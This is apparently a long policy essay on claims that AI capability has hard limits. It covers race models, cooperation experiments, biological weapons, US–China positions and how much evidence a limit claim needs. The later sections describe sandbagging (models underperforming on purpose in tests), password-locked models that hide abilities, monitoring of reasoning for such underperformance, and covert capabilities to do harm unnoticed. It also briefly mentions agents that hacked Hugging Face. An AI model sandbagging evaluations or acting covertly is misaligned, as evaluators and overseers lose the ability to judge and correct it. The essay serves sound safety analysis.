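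Opponents can also make the argument about rivals that Amodei accepted in January. He now answers it partly by combining a slower pace with strict export controls, but he still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. The size of that effect depends on how much Chinese progress relies on American models. This is uncertain, and the case for blocking distillation depends on it too.

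A cap would also delay the benefits of AI. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, even a short delay could lead to many deaths. This is a good argument for raising the cap as soon as it is safe, but someone must be able to tell when that is. Davidmanheim would stop all training until developers had agreed on rules. Stein-Perlman doubts that researchers will soon know how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, in which case developers would have to choose between keeping the cap indefinitely and raising it without that evidence.

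## Whether believing in a limit helps rivals agree or makes them careless

A cap on AI works only if rivals accept it, and they hold back more readily when they think they have little to gain. A shared belief in a hard limit on AI capability might therefore restrain them in some of the ways a treaty would. But it might also convince them that AI poses little danger, which would lead them to drop their precautions.

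### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

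Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. The cost is ε/*n*, because the team would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway and now runs an extra risk of ε when it does. The two balance at

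s = µ/(en)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams, µ = 1 and *e* = 1, *s* is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. That chance rises to 80% with five teams, and falls to zero with two teams and half the enmity.

More information makes the race more dangerous. In the two-team example with *e* = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team knows its own capability, and it is also 67% if both know everything. In the second case, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so if its rival narrows the gap from 0.4 to 0.1, the leader's safety level also falls from 0.4 to 0.1.

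A plateau gives slower teams time to catch up, so in this model it could make a race more dangerous. In August 2025, Sacks found it reassuring that competitors were close, because this suggested that no company would soon build a superintelligence alone. Armstrong and colleagues assume instead that the winner's AI will be extremely powerful. If a hard limit rules out such an AI, the race they model won't happen. The effect of believing in a limit therefore depends on how that belief changes what people think they could win or lose.

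### When a believed limit makes caution pay

Suppose a developer could skip three months of tests. Skipping them would add 0.3 to its chance of winning a prize worth V and 0.1 to its chance of a loss of D, so it is worthwhile when 0.3V is greater than 0.1D. The developer at first values the prize at 100 and the loss at 200, then comes to believe in a limit.

| Effect of the belief | V | D | Gain from haste | Cost of haste | Better choice |
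|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 200 | 30 | 20 | Haste |
| Halves both | 50 | 100 | 15 | 10 | Haste |
| Halves only the prize | 50 | 200 | 15 | 20 | Caution |
| Halves only the loss | 100 | 100 | 30 | 10 | Haste, by a wider margin |

A believed limit therefore helps only if it shrinks the prize sufficiently more than it shrinks the feared harm. With D at 200, caution is the better choice only once V is below about 67. The race model has the same property. Enmity measures a team's gain from beating its rival as a share of everything at stake, so halving all the payoffs changes neither *e* nor the level of safety.

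People who believed in a limit differed in whether they lowered their estimate of the prize or of the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor came closest to lowering only the prize. They doubted that AI would do much better than people using AI, which leaves less to gain from getting there first, but they still took fraud and accidents seriously and wanted society to prepare for them. LeCun's doubts about existential risk mainly lowered his estimate of the harm. This made it easier to defend releasing Meta's models, and Meta's commercial reasons for doing so were as strong as before.

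If superintelligence is impossible, as Dettmers argues, nobody can use it to take control of the world or lose control of the world to it. But Dettmers would still have rivals compete to spread useful AI, so a different race would replace the race to superintelligence.

Believing that no limit is near can also favour restraint, if it increases the harm rivals fear by more than it increases the prize they expect. Amodei moved towards restraint in this way when he changed his mind about a slowdown in 2026.

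A limit that applies only to a rival instead changes how much haste improves a company's chance of winning. If export controls hold Chinese developers back so much that haste adds only 0.1 to an American company's chance, the company's gain from haste falls from 30 to 10, and caution becomes the better choice. Amodei relies on this reasoning when he combines a slower pace with strict controls. But a Chinese developer under the same controls may conclude that it has to hurry.

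### Known and unknown danger thresholds

Research on climate negotiations offers some experimental evidence about limits and cooperation. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, play a game in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid each member of the group €0.05, but if the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, each student announced a non-binding target for the group and a non-binding pledge for themselves.

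Some groups knew the threshold was 150. For others, a spinning wheel set the threshold after they bought their chips, with any number from 100 to 200 equally likely. Half the groups of each kind also faced an uncertain loss of between €10 and €20.

When the students knew the threshold, 18 of 20 groups reached it. When they didn't know it, the loss was certain in 16 of 20 groups and at least 80% likely in the other four. These 20 groups proposed higher targets, about 166 chips on average, but bought fewer than 80. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference.

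The students' incentives explain the collapse. If a group knows it needs 150 chips and has 149, the last chip costs €1 and saves its buyer €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip in that range reduces the chance of the loss by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the €0.05 payment, so the buyer loses money on a €1 chip. The same chip is worth €2 to the whole group. Everyone would be better off if all of them bought more, but each student saves money by leaving it to the others.

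By the same arithmetic, groups should still cooperate when the threshold is slightly uncertain. If it lies between 145 and 155, each chip reduces the chance of the loss by ten percentage points and is worth €1.55 to its buyer. If it lies between 140 and 160, each chip is worth €0.80, which is less than its price. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* by comparing five ranges, with ten groups for each.

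| Range of possible thresholds | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None | 18% |

The students' behavior doesn't show that AI developers would cooperate if they knew exactly where AI's limit was, because the students faced a danger threshold rather than a hard limit on capability. People can cross a danger threshold and will regret it, so knowing where it lies gives each of them a reason to stop short. A hard limit gives them no such reason, because nobody can cross it. Developers who knew exactly where capability ended could still race to that point, and the dangerous abilities might all lie below it.

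For an AI agreement, the most useful thing to discover would therefore be the level at which AI becomes dangerous. Even the common limits that Pachocki proposed leave that level uncertain, because he can't predict which abilities will appear at the level of loss he watches. The experiments suggest that rivals could disagree about how bad a disaster would be and still cooperate, if they agreed closely enough on the level at which it would start.

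Real developers may be harder to restrain than the students, because breaking a pledge might win a company a market, while it saved a student only a few euros. But governments can write penalties into a treaty, whereas the students were anonymous and had no way to punish anyone. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer partly by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. They recommend this kind of enforcement where nobody can locate the threshold.

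### The renunciation of biological weapons

A belief about the limits of biological weapons helped produce an agreement to ban them. In November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up these weapons, destroy its stocks and confine its research to defence. A six-month government review had found that they offered no compelling military advantage. Their effects were hard to predict or control, and the country already had nuclear weapons. In terms of the earlier example, the prize was small and the possible harm was large, so restraint made sense even before any rival agreed to it. In 1972, governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned developing or possessing such weapons.

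The belief was that the weapons had little use, not that they could do little damage. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, a review of a book by the science writer Ed Regis, notes that secret American field trials had shown that they could kill on a mass scale. According to the review, American planners feared that poorer countries would adopt them as a cheap substitute for the atomic bomb. Nixon's announcement was partly meant to persuade those countries that the weapons weren't worth the effort, a message the review calls misleading.

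If that is right, the claim of low military value was made partly to serve policy. Both explanations can be true, because a weapon can add little to a nuclear arsenal and still be very valuable to a country without nuclear weapons. But the case is a reason to be cautious about claims of a limit when they come from the leader in a race, who benefits if others believe them.

The Vietnam War probably gave Nixon another motive. Issues in Science and Technology points out that the United States was heavily criticized in 1969 for using toxic herbicides there. Giving up biological weapons answered some of the critics while letting the army keep the herbicides, which it valued more. Nixon may therefore have offered to give up weapons because of public pressure, and chosen biological ones because they had little military value. Historians still don't know exactly how much each motive mattered.

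The convention had no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its secret programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Ken Alibek, who helped run the programme and later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's announcement.

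A belief that a weapon is useless can make a ban easy to sign, but it also weakens the case for paying for inspections or accepting foreign inspectors. The ban then depends on every party continuing to hold that belief. The American renunciation may still have been right, since it removed one large arsenal and gave other countries a norm to follow.

AI would be harder to give up than biological weapons, which had no customers outside the military. A model that is useless as a weapon can still earn its owner billions of dollars, so a belief that AI has little military use would remove only part of the incentive to build it.

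### Whether plateaus breed complacency

In August 2024, a few months before the reports that AI had hit a wall, the policy researcher Anton Leicht argued in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* that if progress reached a plateau, politicians would relax and companies would press them to remove rules in order to restart it. Leicht also warned that people who had predicted rapidly growing danger would seem to have raised a false alarm, and that officials might then distrust even their sensible proposals.

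Risks could build up in the meantime. Chips would keep getting cheaper and more people would depend on AI, so the next advance would use more computing power and spread faster. Leicht asks readers to imagine that the language models of 2024 had arrived when computing was 100 times cheaper, which would have left governments much less time to respond.

In the earlier example, complacency means that D falls while V stays the same. The White House's response to GPT-5 partly fits, since its advisers dismissed the danger but kept talking about a race with China. However, the White House's main policies were older than GPT-5, and other governments did not relax. Between August and December 2025, the EU's duties for the largest models took effect, and California and New York enacted their own laws.

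The Lighthill case supports Leicht more strongly, since the loss of confidence in British AI lasted almost a decade. But Lighthill's survey mostly removed support for research, at a time when AI posed little danger, so the case is weak evidence about whether pessimistic governments neglect safety.

Some evidence supports the second half of Leicht's argument, about what follows a plateau. If gw is right that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell so fast in 2026 because the company was catching up, that is close to what Leicht described. But measured capabilities did not speed up along with the fall in loss, so anyone preparing for a sudden jump in ability would not have found one.

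Leicht assumes that a plateau will probably be temporary. If one proved permanent, a government that had relaxed would lose less, though it would still have to deal with the misuse of existing systems. His remedy is for governments to hire experts and give them the access and tools to follow the technology, which would help governments notice either a recovery or a permanent halt. He also advises campaigners to mention the possibility of a plateau in advance, so that a slow year doesn't discredit them.

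### When rivals hold different beliefs

Someone who believes in a low limit should readily accept some agreements. Suppose one government thinks AI can never pass a level of 100 on some scale, and another expects it to reach 200. The first government should be happy to sign a cap at 120, because it would expect to give up nothing. However, it would have little reason to pay for inspections, and if AI later reached 119, it would be as tempted to cheat as anyone else. Biological weapons show how such an agreement can fail.

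A rival that believes in a limit may also refuse to agree, either because it objects to inspectors in its data centres or because it suspects that warnings about dangers it considers impossible are really meant to slow it down. China expressed this suspicion in response to the American warnings of 2026. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, writes that Beijing dismissed some of them as "fearmongering" intended to hold China back. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the state newspaper Global Times called Anthropic's plea for a slowdown a "Cold War" tactic.

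Chinese officials were not relying on a low limit, though. The Straits Times traces their concern about losing control of AI to a government safety framework of September 2024, which said future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power. A version published a year later added that AI's intelligence could increase suddenly and by much more than expected. Thorbecke reports that a newer framework warns of a self-accelerating trend. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping said AI should always remain under human control.

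The Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, went further. In July its website published *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary by Zhong (2026) on the OpenAI agents that had hacked Hugging Face. Zhong quoted LeCun's view that fears of an AI takeover project human behaviour onto machines, then concluded that more and more people regard loss of control as a real risk. In November, Qing (2026) wrote in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* that traditional methods can hardly predict the limits of what advanced agents can do. Qing warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival.

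Qing claims only that nobody knows where the hard limit is, not that there isn't one. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. But the essay doesn't call for slowing down, and some readers took it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change in policy.

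Other Chinese writers do claim that AI has limits. *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes an article by the scholar Jiang Yuhao, who argues that current models can handle only explicit, repetitive tasks that people can write down as rules. Jiang also notes that AI has done little to raise productivity outside the technology industry. Both points are about present models, and the mathematical discoveries of 2026 are hard to reconcile with the first.

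Zhou (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, says that the industry now sees electricity, rather than chips, as the "hard constraint" on AI computing. This constraint affects countries unequally. Zhou lists China's western energy hubs among the places where new data centres are clustering, and describes slow grid connections and high prices elsewhere. A Chinese planner who accepts this account could conclude that China's position will improve with time, and that belief would give the planner little reason to accept a cap.

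Chinese companies seem to expect very capable AI, but not all-powerful AI. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese laboratories define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work". jacquesthibs similarly has the impression that they believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. Zhipu nevertheless wants its next model to be "fully self-training". ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* reports that many Chinese scientists also see self-improvement as a path to AGI, but do not expect the rapid, software-driven explosion that people in Silicon Valley do.

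Some analysts doubt this distinction. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American think tank, argues that the Chinese state sees AGI as attainable and necessary. It quotes Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, who called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. CSET also considers China to be racing the United States to build AGI, with the Chinese government's support. American officials could therefore be wrong to assume either that China is indifferent to AGI or that it wants exactly what Silicon Valley wants.

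The American government's position in September 2026 was almost the opposite of Qiushi's. Stan (2026), in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, reports that Trump promised to encourage the technology instead of reining it in. The week before, he had called fears of human extinction a hoax. A government has the most reason to hurry when it believes the prize is large and the danger small. China did not slow down either, although Qiushi's warnings would seem to favour caution.

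One reason may be that China is behind. Thorbecke quotes Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, who wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks American companies were debating, and suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up. If the danger starts at the frontier, a country that is behind has little reason to stop before getting there. The leading country worries that its rival will catch up, so each side can accept that AI is dangerous and still find a reason to continue.

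Distrust is another reason. Qing blames repeated rounds of export controls for damaging the trust needed for joint risk assessment and limits on military AI. Distrust corresponds to enmity in the race model, and teams can reduce it without agreeing on how capable AI will become. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Qiushi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) recommends a similar approach, starting with less sensitive work such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief.

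On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" on AI. jacquesthibs notes that China's record of the meeting gives little more detail. The only specific point came from the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who said they had agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. A government can accept that rule whether it expects AI to stop improving next year or to keep improving indefinitely.

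## What evidence a limit claim should need before it guides a decision

Most safety decisions depend on how capable AI will become, so the people making them have to judge claims about its limits, often without the training to check the technical argument. They can still ask what kind of evidence supports a claim. This table ranks four common kinds from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Usual gap |
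|---|---|---|
| Theorem | No system that fits the definitions can ever do better | Real systems may not fit the definitions, or the limited quantity may not matter |
| Physical law | No machine of any design can use less energy or send signals faster | Nobody knows how little computation the ability requires |
| Fitted trend | Where a measure will probably go next if conditions stay the same | The same data fit very different ceilings |
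| Repeated failure | Certain systems, given certain tools and time, have not succeeded yet | More attempts, a better method or the next model may succeed |

The most certain evidence for a limit is often the least relevant to the decision. A theorem about arithmetic is certain, but we can learn little from it about whether a model can rob a bank. If the model tries to break into a replica of the bank's network and fails, that result is more relevant, though it is only weak evidence that the model couldn't rob the bank.

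### Theorems and physical laws

A 2026 proof established a hard limit on multiplying large tables of numbers. As Maier explains, multiplying two n-by-n tables takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions aren't counted. No future method can therefore lower the power below 9/4. For n = 10,000, the minimum is 500 million of these operations, while the ordinary method takes n³, or a trillion. OpenAI had published a method in October that reaches the power 9/4, and *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) sets out its steps.

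Training a model consists mostly of such multiplications, but the theorem limits the number of operations, not the usefulness of the result. A developer can speed up each multiplication by rounding the numbers, accept an approximate answer, or design a model that needs fewer multiplications. At n = 10,000, the ordinary method also uses 2,000 times as many operations as the proven minimum.

Progress stalled for a long time near a power of 2.37, but that was not a limit. After OpenAI's October result, three mathematicians showed that the same kind of argument could not get below 9/4. Their result applied to only one method, and ruling out every other method took a separate 111-page proof.

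In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli proved that every language model must sometimes give false answers, which researchers call hallucinations. The proof numbers all possible models and all possible questions. It then defines the right answer to question 1 as an answer that model 1 does not give, the right answer to question 2 as one that neither model 1 nor model 2 gives, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong on the question with its own number and on every later question.

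Critics accept the proof's logic but dispute its assumptions. The proof uses a "truth" constructed to contradict the models, so it doesn't show how often a model will be wrong about medicine or law. It also applies to any computer program, and to people if a computer could in principle simulate a brain. And it counts "I don't know" as an error. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that a program could avoid hallucinating in the ordinary sense by answering a fixed list of questions correctly, doing sums with a calculator, and replying "I don't know" to everything else. A hospital deciding whether to use a model needs to know its error rate on medical questions, which the theorem can't provide.

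Physical laws apply even to machines that nobody has invented, but to show that they rule out an ability, someone must know the minimum number of operations it requires. Nobody knows that number for designing a virus or deceiving a bank's staff.

### Why early data cannot locate a ceiling

Many limit claims come from fitting a curve to past progress. Growth towards a ceiling often follows a logistic curve, the usual form of S-curve. If a quantity starts at 1 and has a ceiling K, its value is

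x = K / (1 + (K − 1)/g)

Here g is how many times the quantity would have multiplied by then if it had no ceiling.

| Growth without a ceiling (g) | Value with a ceiling of 100 | Value with a ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 20-fold | 17 | 20 |
| 50-fold | 34 | 48 |
| 200-fold | 67 | 167 |

At fivefold growth, the two quantities differ by less than 4%, although one ceiling is ten times as high as the other. No measure of AI capability is that precise. For example, the top of METR's range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was almost five times the bottom. At fiftyfold growth, the gap is large enough to notice, but by then the quantity with the lower ceiling is a third of the way to that ceiling.

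Epidemiologists also struggle to predict when growth will peak, even though an epidemic certainly has a ceiling, the size of the population. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic cannot be precisely forecast*, fitted a model of infection and lockdown to Spain's Covid-19 figures. They could not tell from a slowdown in new infections when the peak would come, or even whether the lockdown was strict enough to cause one. Their forecasts were reliable for a short time, after which the range of possible outcomes widened extremely quickly.

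Better data would not have solved this, because the same thing happened with error-free artificial data. The researchers recommended giving probabilities for different outcomes instead of a precise forecast. AI is also hard to forecast because developers can change the method halfway through, as suggested by OpenAI's loss figures, which were nearly flat for years before falling steeply.

### The dispute over METR's task lengths

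*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The growth of this measure is the best-known trend in AI capability. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data did not support exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to the data and found that its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, had already passed. They presented the curve to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not as a rigorous forecast.

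On a logistic curve, the inflection point is at half the ceiling, so a quantity that has passed it can never double again. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 50 minutes, a figure discussed in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). If Opus 4.5 was past the inflection point of such a curve, no later model could reach 9 hours 40 minutes.

Later that February, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours. The confidence interval ran from 6 to 98 hours, so that estimate alone could not refute the curve. But METR's June 2026 progress report says agents could by then complete some tasks that would take people weeks, such as recreating a complex program without seeing its code. Although those tasks come from a different test, the result is hard to reconcile with a ceiling below ten hours.

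The exponential forecasts also have problems. The tasks behind the original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's February 2026 progress report. Estimates of longer time horizons therefore depend heavily on the few longest tasks and on the curve the researchers choose.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined another weakness in METR's analysis, which treated the time people need for each task as exactly known, although some tasks had few or no successful human attempts. Allowing for this uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The time horizons were less reliable, because a systematic error as large as the differences between people would make them 2.3 times too high or too low. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could also change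 the doubling time.

The shape of a performance curve depends on the metric. Suppose a model's ratio of successes to failures quadruples every year, from 1:4 to 1:1, 4:1 and 16:1. Its success rate goes from 20% to 50%, 80% and 94%. A chart of the ratio shows exponential growth, while a chart of the success rate for the same model shows an S-curve flattening out.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that saying AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" requires a scale with equal steps, like the degrees on a thermometer, and that no such scale exists for AI capability. Existing tests can often show that one model is better than another, but not by how much.

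### What repeated failure shows

If a model fails a task 100 times in a row, and the attempts are independent, a tester can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 3%. But a model with a 1% success rate has a 37% chance of failing all 100 attempts, and if it then tries 1,000 more times, it is almost certain to succeed at least once.

Repeated failure is also weak evidence about what a larger effort could achieve. In August 2026, OpenAI's Noam Brown said that a model which had just solved ten major open problems had failed at others and had not solved any Millennium Prize problem. But he added that OpenAI had not spent much on each attempt, as Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The company announced its Navier–Stokes proof the following month, after putting 10,000 agents to work on one problem.

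Human failure can mislead experts in the same way. The mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. For decades, most mathematicians believed that no arrangement could do much better than a square grid. OpenAI announced that an AI model had disproved this by finding arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for infinitely many values of n. A mathematician then showed that δ can be 0.014, a small improvement over the grid but enough to disprove the conjecture. Lighthill made a similar mistake in 1973 when he took the failures of early programs as a guide to what learning could achieve.

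A lack of known successes is better evidence of a limit when a success would have been easy to notice. METR's June 2026 progress report counts "noteworthy absences of evidence" among its sources. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that models can already run large frauds unaided. If such frauds would have an 80% chance of being discovered, and none has been, the probability falls to 8%. If they would have only a 20% chance of being discovered, it falls only to 26%. A lack of known cases is therefore much weaker evidence against abilities that criminals, or the models themselves, could keep hidden.

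### Safety cases based on inability

Developers already use limit claims to justify releasing models. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) identifies four main arguments that a developer can make. The developer can argue that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting (inability), that safeguards would prevent one (control), that the system would not cause one even if it could (trustworthiness), or that trustworthy AI advisers judge the system to be safe (deference).

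Inability arguments are the simplest of these, because a model that can't do something dangerous doesn't need good intentions or strong safeguards. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely more on the other arguments as models become more powerful. An inability argument makes a much narrower claim than an argument for a hard limit on AI. It concerns one model and its likely uses, so the developer has to make it again for the next model.

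Testers can support a claim about a model's limits only if they draw out its full ability, which they call elicitation. A model may fail a test because it has poor tools, bad instructions or too little time, and a criminal might improve on any of these. It may also do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden abilities without it. Further training on a few good worked examples often succeeded. Without good examples the method was less reliable, which is a serious weakness if a model can do something that no human tester can demonstrate.

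When METR evaluated GPT-5, it had an AI system read the model's written reasoning for signs of sandbagging (strategic underperformance), and asked OpenAI to complete a checklist about whether the results could be misleading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be sandbagging, but warned that the approach would need a lot of work as models improved.

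In June 2026, METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, but the tests were too easy to find an upper limit to the model's abilities. Mythos 5 completed some tasks that no public model had completed before. METR still judged that it probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and made poor choices about what to measure.

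METR's September 2026 evaluation of Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 tests, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own over ten working days. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

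### METR's review of Anthropic's low-risk conclusion

In August 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of the catastrophic risks from its models. One of these is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". It had kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because models had become too capable for its best tests.

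Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines several arguments about misalignment. It first claims that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed. It then argues that severe misalignment is unlikely and that safeguards would probably limit the harm. The limitations it lists include that covert capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes and could change suddenly as models grow.

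In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

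So the low rating depended mostly on a limit claim about the current models, at a time when testers could no longer find the upper limit of those models' abilities. The rating may still be right, since poor judgement on long projects is a real weakness. But if the next model doesn't have that weakness, its developer will need much better evidence about alignment and safeguards to reach the same conclusion.

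The review was itself limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR had found a similar gap between evidence and conclusion in its May 2026 review, when it judged that Anthropic's February assessment did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion about the risk from automated research.

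### How confident a decision-maker needs to be

The confidence that a limit claim needs depends on what happens if it is wrong. Suppose a precaution costs c, and p is the probability that the claim is true and the precaution therefore unnecessary. If the claim is false, dropping the precaution leads to an expected loss L that it would have prevented. Dropping it saves c and risks an average loss of (1 − p)L, so it makes sense only if

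(1 − p)L < c, or p > 1 − c/L

With L = 1,000 and c = 10, p must be above 99%. Someone who is 95% sure would save 10 by dropping the precaution but lose 50 on average. If the argument depends on four steps, as limit claims usually do, each must be about 99.75% certain for all four to hold with 99% probability. The adviser in the substation example was 80% sure of each step, which is far below that threshold.

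Dropping an expensive precaution requires less confidence in a limit than dropping an inexpensive one. Suppose a precaution would prevent a loss of 1,000 if the limit turned out not to exist. If the precaution costs 10, dropping it is justified only when we are more than 99% sure of the limit. If it costs 300, being more than 70% sure is enough. A weak trend might therefore be enough to reject a ban on large training runs, but not to cancel an inexpensive incident-reporting system.

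One objection is that people can justify any precaution by imagining a large enough disaster. The rule partly prevents this because L includes only the loss that the precaution is expected to prevent. If a disaster would cause a loss of 10,000 and have a 10% chance of happening if the limit did not exist, and the precaution would stop half of such disasters, L is 500. These numbers will often be guesses, but writing them down helps people see whether they disagree about the limit, the harm or the usefulness of the precaution.

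The required confidence also falls if people can correct a mistake in time. Suppose a warning sign has a 90% chance of appearing early enough to restore the precaution at its full cost of 10. If the limit claim is false, the expected loss is 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 10, or 109, and the required confidence falls from 99% to about 91%. A company can restore tests it dropped for its own service, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded, so open release still requires 99% confidence.

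### Expiry dates, warning signs and false alarms

A limit claim based on tests should have an expiry date. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an early version of this idea. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, and applied the argument to future models only within a stated scope. A decision-maker can add a date by estimating how soon models might gain the ability they are claimed to lack.

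For example, suppose the best model can complete eight-hour tasks, and an attack on a power grid would require a 64-hour task. If the time horizon might double every four months, models could make the three doublings needed in 12 months. If restoring the precaution takes six months, the claim should expire after six months, so that the precaution can be back in place by then.

Errors in the starting point can greatly shorten the time for which a limit claim is safe to rely on. If the time horizon is 2.3 times as long as estimated, the largest error ErnestScribbler considered, the model is less than two doublings from the dangerous level, and that time would be only about five weeks.

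A warning sign works best when its definition is fixed in advance and someone other than the developer decides whether it has appeared. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for automated research, but METR found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed it. Anthropic's August assessment also changed the threshold's definition. The change may have been an improvement, but outsiders can't easily rely on a threshold that is redefined while people are arguing about whether it has been crossed.

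False alarms also do harm. If a test labels 5% of safe models as dangerous, a company that tests ten safe models a year has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. If each false alarm stops a release for months, patients may wait longer for a useful medical tool and staff may start to ignore the test. With a milder first response, such as a week of closer testing, the company can keep a sensitive test without a long delay after every false alarm.

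### The same burden for claims that no limit exists

The rule also applies to people who want new measures because they expect AI to keep improving. If q is the probability that AI reaches the dangerous level while a measure is in force, the measure is worthwhile when qL exceeds c. With L = 1,000, a measure that costs 10 is worthwhile if q is above 1%, but one that costs 300 is worthwhile only if q is above 30%. The burden of proof therefore depends more on the measure's cost than on which side makes the claim.

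Almost no safety or governance measure requires proof that AI has no hard limit. A government that wants better defences against hacking next year needs evidence about next year's models, and a short extrapolation may provide it. The evidence for longer-range claims is much weaker. No theorem shows that AI can improve indefinitely, and a high physical limit shows only that there is room for improvement.

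METR's time-horizon trend is the most common support for longer forecasts. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises its use to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. The time horizon measures software tasks, so that conclusion needs separate evidence about other work. Anyone who claims that progress will be unbroken also has to explain why the next method will arrive before the current one stops improving, because past success at finding new methods doesn't guarantee that it will.

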